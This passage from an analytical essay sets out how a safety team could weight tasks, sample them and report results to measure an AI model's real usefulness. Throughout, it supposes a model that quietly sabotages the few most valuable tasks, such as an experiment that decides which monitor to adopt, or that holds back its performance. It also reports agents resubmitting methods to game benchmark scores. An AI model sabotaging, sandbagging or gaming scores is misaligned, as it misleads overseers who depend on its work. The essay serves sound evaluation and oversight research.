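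Newer models do much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. The Center didn't publish dollar figures with these results, but it found that success rates don't fall, and may rise slightly, as projects take people longer. Weighting by hours would therefore change the results little. Since price mostly follows hours in this index, weighting by price might not change them much either, unless the models failed the few most expensive projects.

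Measuring by value also makes it more important to grade the valuable work correctly. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about earlier models' overall success rate. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human graders gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture made by an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice that the model is crude. The automated judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help compare them, but it couldn't measure how much of the value a client received.

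All of these projects are also separate jobs with clear instructions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that high scores wouldn't mean a model could take over a whole profession.

### When more work produces little more value

Counting tasks can mislead even without sabotage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools privately. The table shows how much each measure of output grew for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person,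 and agents that work alone.

| What a developer produces | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The tools appear to have nearly tripled developers' output when it is measured by commits, but to have raised it by 30% when it is measured by releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps has risen overall. However, total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased, and a growing share of them fail to find even a modest audience.

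The explanation Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort at each stage and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that it replaces it poorly. To see what this implies, suppose the two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays the same. If the earlier stage produces *x* times as much as before, the next stage produces

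(½*x*<sup>−3</sup> + ½)<sup>−1/3</sup>

times as much. With *x* = 2.8 this is 1.24, and even with unlimited code it is only 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption made for this example, but whatever the weights, output has a ceiling as long as people do part of the work and AI can't easily replace them.

Releases aren't the same as value either, since a script that nobody outside a company sees could save a team weeks of work. Demirer and colleagues didn't cover internal business software, and they could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, though the matching and several other checks reduce the risk that their timing explains the results.

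The gap between activity and value can be even larger in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computation. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

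The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Even so, the authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small tests that couldn't settle the question. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five hours. The other tested six signals from inside a model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would help.

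Suppose a project like this has 300 steps, and the agent gets all of them right except four judgements: which data to use, whether a failed test settles the matter, when to start again and what to conclude. A grader who counts steps would give the agent 99%, even though it hasn't answered the project's question.

AI reviewers had given the agents many of the objections that the human authors later considered the most damaging, but had listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agents gave all of these about equal weight when they needed to weight them by importance, and they mostly responded by adding caveats.

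Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. So targeted sabotage would produce a high *Q* with a low *U*, but so can a model that is good at routine work and poor at judgement. The evidence is limited to two papers, and the graders had their own preferred approach and knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders did find a few minor results interesting, so the value wasn't zero. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

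Partial credit can hide the same problem within a single task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average when Epoch AI graded them on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch tested newer models, none of the six met its standard for an employee. Meeting two-thirds of the requirements doesn't necessarily provide two-thirds of the value, because the missing third may be what makes the work usable.

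### Choosing the weights

A safety team can weight its tasks in at least five ways. Each can be suitable for a reasonable question, but not always the one the team is asking.

**Market price** measures very different kinds of work in one unit, the amount somebody was willing to pay. It suits a company that wants to know how much money a model saves. But price also depends on how long the work takes and how many people can do it. A contractor might charge the same for 40 hours of polishing a demonstration as for 40 hours of writing the code that scores the monitors. The demonstration matters to a few viewers, while an error in the scoring code could lead the company to adopt the worse monitor. Buyers also pay for what they gain themselves, and much of the benefit of preventing an AI disaster would go to people who never paid for the research. A price-weighted score can therefore stay high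 even when a model spoils low-priced work that safety depends on.

**Human hours** are easier to find for work done inside a company. They measure how much labour a model could replace, and OpenAI uses a similar unit when it compares its agents' effort with human workdays. But long tasks aren't always important, and short ones can be. For example, a quick test of a training setting can decide whether a month-long comparison is valid. Weighting tasks by hours would give a high score to a model that does every long job well but gets every short decision wrong.

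**Expert ratings before the work** can take into account what a task is for, which price and hours don't. If the team records the ratings before the work begins, the model's output can't influence them. Their weakness is that experts have limited foresight, as even panels of scientists did when judging grants.

The rating scale can distort measured usefulness as much as bad judgement can. In the example of the thousand tasks, where ten are worth 100 each and the rest 1, suppose experts identify all ten correctly but rate them 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 and everything else 1. If a model then ruins the ten important tasks, *U* calculated from the ratings is 0.86, while the true figure is 0.45. Experts should instead estimate how many times more valuable one task is than another, or how many months the team would lose without it.

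**Value of information** is how much a result would improve a decision. By this measure, even an elaborate experiment can be worthless if nobody would act on it. But the estimate depends on probabilities that people have to guess. In the earlier choice between two safeguards, an honest result was worth half as much if the team was 80% sure of its first guess instead of 60%. The method also gives no weight to work that informs no decision, such as building the monitor that the company has already chosen. It gives little weight to routine checks, so a team worried about sabotage should add the possible loss from a false result as a separate figure.

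**Judging importance afterwards** lets people use everything they have learned since the work was done. They can recognize, for example, that a small function affected forty experiments. But hindsight undervalues sensible experiments that found nothing, and the judgment may come too late to correct anything.

Rating a task's value after seeing its result can also hide sabotage. If a model spoils a promising experiment, the result looks dull, the team abandons the idea and a reviewer later marks the task as unimportant. In the thousand-task example, if reviewers therefore give the ten ruined tasks a value of 1, *U* comes out at 0.89 and doesn't reflect the loss. To avoid this, reviewers should judge what a good result would have been worth, preferably without seeing the one the model delivered.

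These weights aren't independent evidence. Freelancers often set prices by the hour, and reviewers remember what the experts said at the start. Two related weightings that give a similar *U* therefore add little confidence. A large difference is more informative, because it usually comes from a few tasks that someone can examine.

### What weighting costs in precision

An average over a thousand tasks is usually quite precise, since good and bad luck largely cancel out. With weights, a few tasks contribute most of the average, so much less of the luck cancels. If quality varies independently from task to task with the same standard deviation *s*, the standard error of *U* is

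*s* × √(Σ *v*²) / Σ *v*

With equal values this is the familiar *s*/√*N*. A weighted batch is therefore as precise as a smaller batch of equally valuable tasks, whose number is the effective sample size:

(Σ *v*)² / Σ *v*²

For a large lognormal batch, this is the number of tasks divided by *e*<sup>σ²</sup>. The table applies it to 1,000 tasks. The last column assumes the model either passes or fails each task, with a 90% chance of passing.

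| How value is spread | Effective sample size | Standard error of *U* |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks equal | 1,000 | 0.009 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 368 | 0.016 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 105 | 0.029 |
| Ten tasks hold half the value | 39 | 0.048 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 18 | 0.070 |

With σ = 2, a thousand tasks give as much information as 18 equal ones, and a 95% confidence interval around a *U* of 0.80 would run from about 0.66 to 0.94. Many batches would appear to have a larger effective sample size because they happen to contain none of the rarest and largest values. But those are the tasks the team would most like to know about, so 18 is a better guide to how well past work predicts future work. For a Pareto distribution with α of 2 or less, the effective sample size becomes a smaller fraction of the batch as the batch grows.

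These figures assume that the team grades all thousand tasks. If it grades only 100, picked at random, there is a 35% chance that none comes from the most valuable 1%. It would need to grade 258 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A team that misses all of them gets no warning, because its sample looks complete and usually gives too small a margin of error.

The team can do better by making a task's chance of selection proportional to its value. Task *i* then has a chance of *v<sub>i</sub>*/Σ*v* on each draw, so the expected quality of a drawn task is

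Σ (*v<sub>i</sub>*/Σ*v*) × *q<sub>i</sub>* = *U*

The plain average of the grades is now an unbiased estimate of *U*, without further weighting. If *U* is 0.9 and each task is graded pass or fail, 100 draws give a standard error of 0.03. With σ = 2, a uniform sample would need about 5,500 tasks to match that.

Auditors use a version of this called monetary-unit sampling. They treat each recorded dollar as a separate item, pick dollars at regular intervals from a random starting point, and examine the invoice each one belongs to. In the thousand-task example, the values total 1,990 points. If the team picks 20 points, one every 99.5, it is certain to pick each of the ten tasks worth 100, along with about ten ordinary ones. If the model has ruined the important tasks, the average grade will be close to the true *U* of 0.45. A uniform sample of 20 tasks would include none of the ruined ones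 82% of the time.

However, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the team guesses each task's value. Suppose a saboteur ruins the 1% of tasks that are actually most valuable, which hold 37% of the value when σ = 2. If the team samples tasks by guessed values that vary as much as the true values but have a targeting accuracy of 0.5, the average grade can be expected to fall by only about 9%. At an accuracy of 0.75, it can be expected to fall by about 20%. Grading more tasks reduces random error but doesn't correct the bias caused by inaccurate guesses.

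If the team later learns better values, it can correct the estimate by weighting each graded task by its new value divided by the value used for sampling. This works only if every task had some chance of selection, including tasks the team had considered worthless. The corrected estimate is also very imprecise if an important task had only a tiny chance. Drawing half the sample by estimated value and half uniformly limits both problems, because each task then has at least half the chance it would have had in a uniform sample.

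### When nobody trusts the weights

If the team doesn't know what its tasks are worth, it can still report how bad the loss could be. The worst loss from reducing a fraction *p* of perfectly done tasks to 0 is the top share *L*(*p*), which the team can report for several plausible distributions of task value, as in the earlier table. This measures how exposed the work is, not how well a particular model did it. The team can use it to compare ways of organising the work, for example to see how much the exposure falls if three groups run the deciding experiment instead of one.

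The team can also calculate a minimum for *U* from its grades alone if it is confident that no task is worth more than *c* times the average. *U* is lowest when the tasks the model did worst are each worth that maximum. So *U* can't be lower than the average quality of the worst 1/*c* of the tasks.

In the thousand-task example, the model scores 0 on ten tasks and 0.9 on the rest. If no task is worth more than twice the average, *U* is at least 0.88, the average score on the worst half of the tasks. If a task can be worth up to 50 times the average, the lower bound falls to 0.45, the average score on the worst 2%. This is almost exactly the value of *U* when the ten ruined tasks are the important ones.

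This guarantee is at least as good as the earlier one, which used only *Q*, and often better. But it soon becomes useless as ordinary failures increase. If a model fails 10% of its tasks completely and some tasks can be worth ten times the average, the guaranteed minimum is 0, even though the model is probably worth having. The guarantee also requires grading every task, or a sample large enough to show how well the model does on its worst 1/*c* of tasks.

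Another way to avoid weighting tasks is to score the outcome of the whole project. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors graded the finished papers. Nobody had to decide how much a literature search was worth compared with the choice of a data set, because each affected the grade only through the finished paper.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 paper from Anthropic, scores outcomes with benchmarks instead. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that make small language models less prone to ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. The agents proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

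A method's score on each benchmark is the fraction it closes of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The scale is much like the one for task quality: 1 is perfect, 0 is no improvement, and a negative score means the model got worse. Chen and colleagues combine three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the corresponding root. With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. If the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, the total is zero, so a method can't make up for failing at one part of the problem by doing well at the others.

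Chen and colleagues add several protections against methods that only look good. An operating-system barrier keeps one benchmark hidden from the agents. They disqualify a method if the trained model gets significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also test the selected methods on larger models and in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The best method for each misbehaviour closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents could optimise, and also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

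If a flaw in one step of this research makes the final method worse, the score falls, whether or not anyone knew that the step was important. But outcome scoring has serious limits:

- It needs an outcome that someone can measure. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, which includes much of safety research. The benchmarks are only stand-ins for how a model behaves in use, and a method could damage abilities that nobody tested.
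- Repeated attempts inflate the best score. Chen and colleagues note this about their comparison with human researchers, where the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. They also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.
- A good outcome doesn't show that the model did its best. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%. Without the released version for comparison, nobody could say whether 65% was impressive or the work of a model holding back.
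- Each project yields only one outcome, so a team would need many projects to tell a bad model from bad luck. Someone also has to decide how much each project matters, which brings back the problem of weights at a higher level.

### What a report could look like

The safety team could combine these measures at the end of its half-year, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose it graded the deciding experiment, all ten repairs to shared code, 30 of the 89 ordinary experiments and 100 of the 900 small jobs. Two other groups had repeated the deciding experiment and contradicted the model's result, so the team discarded that result before it did any harm and graded its quality as 0.

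| Kind of task | Number | Hours each | Rated before | Value of information | Judged afterwards | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small jobs | 900 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary experiments | 89 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Repairs to shared code | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0.80 |
| Deciding experiment | 1 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The team can use these figures to calculate one row for each weighting. Price and hours share a row, on the assumption that a contractor would charge by the hour. The margin is a 95% interval that covers only the error from grading a sample. The last column shows the worst-case loss, which is the share of value that a saboteur could destroy by ruining the ten most valuable tasks.

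| Weight | Usefulness | Margin | Effective sample size | Worst loss from ruining ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*Q*) | 0.94 | ±0.04 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Hours or price | 0.88 | ±0.04 | 184 | 10% |
| Rated before | 0.76 | ±0.03 | 29 | 21% |
| Judged afterwards | 0.68 | ±0.02 | 15 | 39% |
| Value of information | 0.42 | ±0.04 | 4 | 58% |

The scores differ between weightings by far more than their margins of error, so grading more small jobs would hardly help. Almost all of the difference comes from the deciding experiment. Without it, every weighting would give a score between 0.90 and 0.94. A good report would name that experiment and explain what went wrong with it, because an average shows neither.

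The effective sample sizes are too small for the report to support much of a prediction about the next half-year. Weighted by value of information, the model's record is about as informative as four tasks of equal value. One more decisive experiment could greatly raise or lower the estimate of the model's usefulness.

The guaranteed minimum is weak here. About 5.7% of the tasks failed, so *U* is at least 0.72 if no task is worth more than five times the average. But the team can't rely on that assumption, because the deciding experiment takes over 50 times as many hours as the average task and the experts rated it about 180 times as valuable.

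The report should also give the outcome of the whole project. Here, the company adopted the better monitor. Taken alone, this outcome would make the model look successful, although people got the right answer by repeating its most important work. If nobody had repeated the experiment and the team had believed a reversed result, with a quality of −1.5, *U* weighted by value of information would be −0.37, while *Q* would still round to 0.94.
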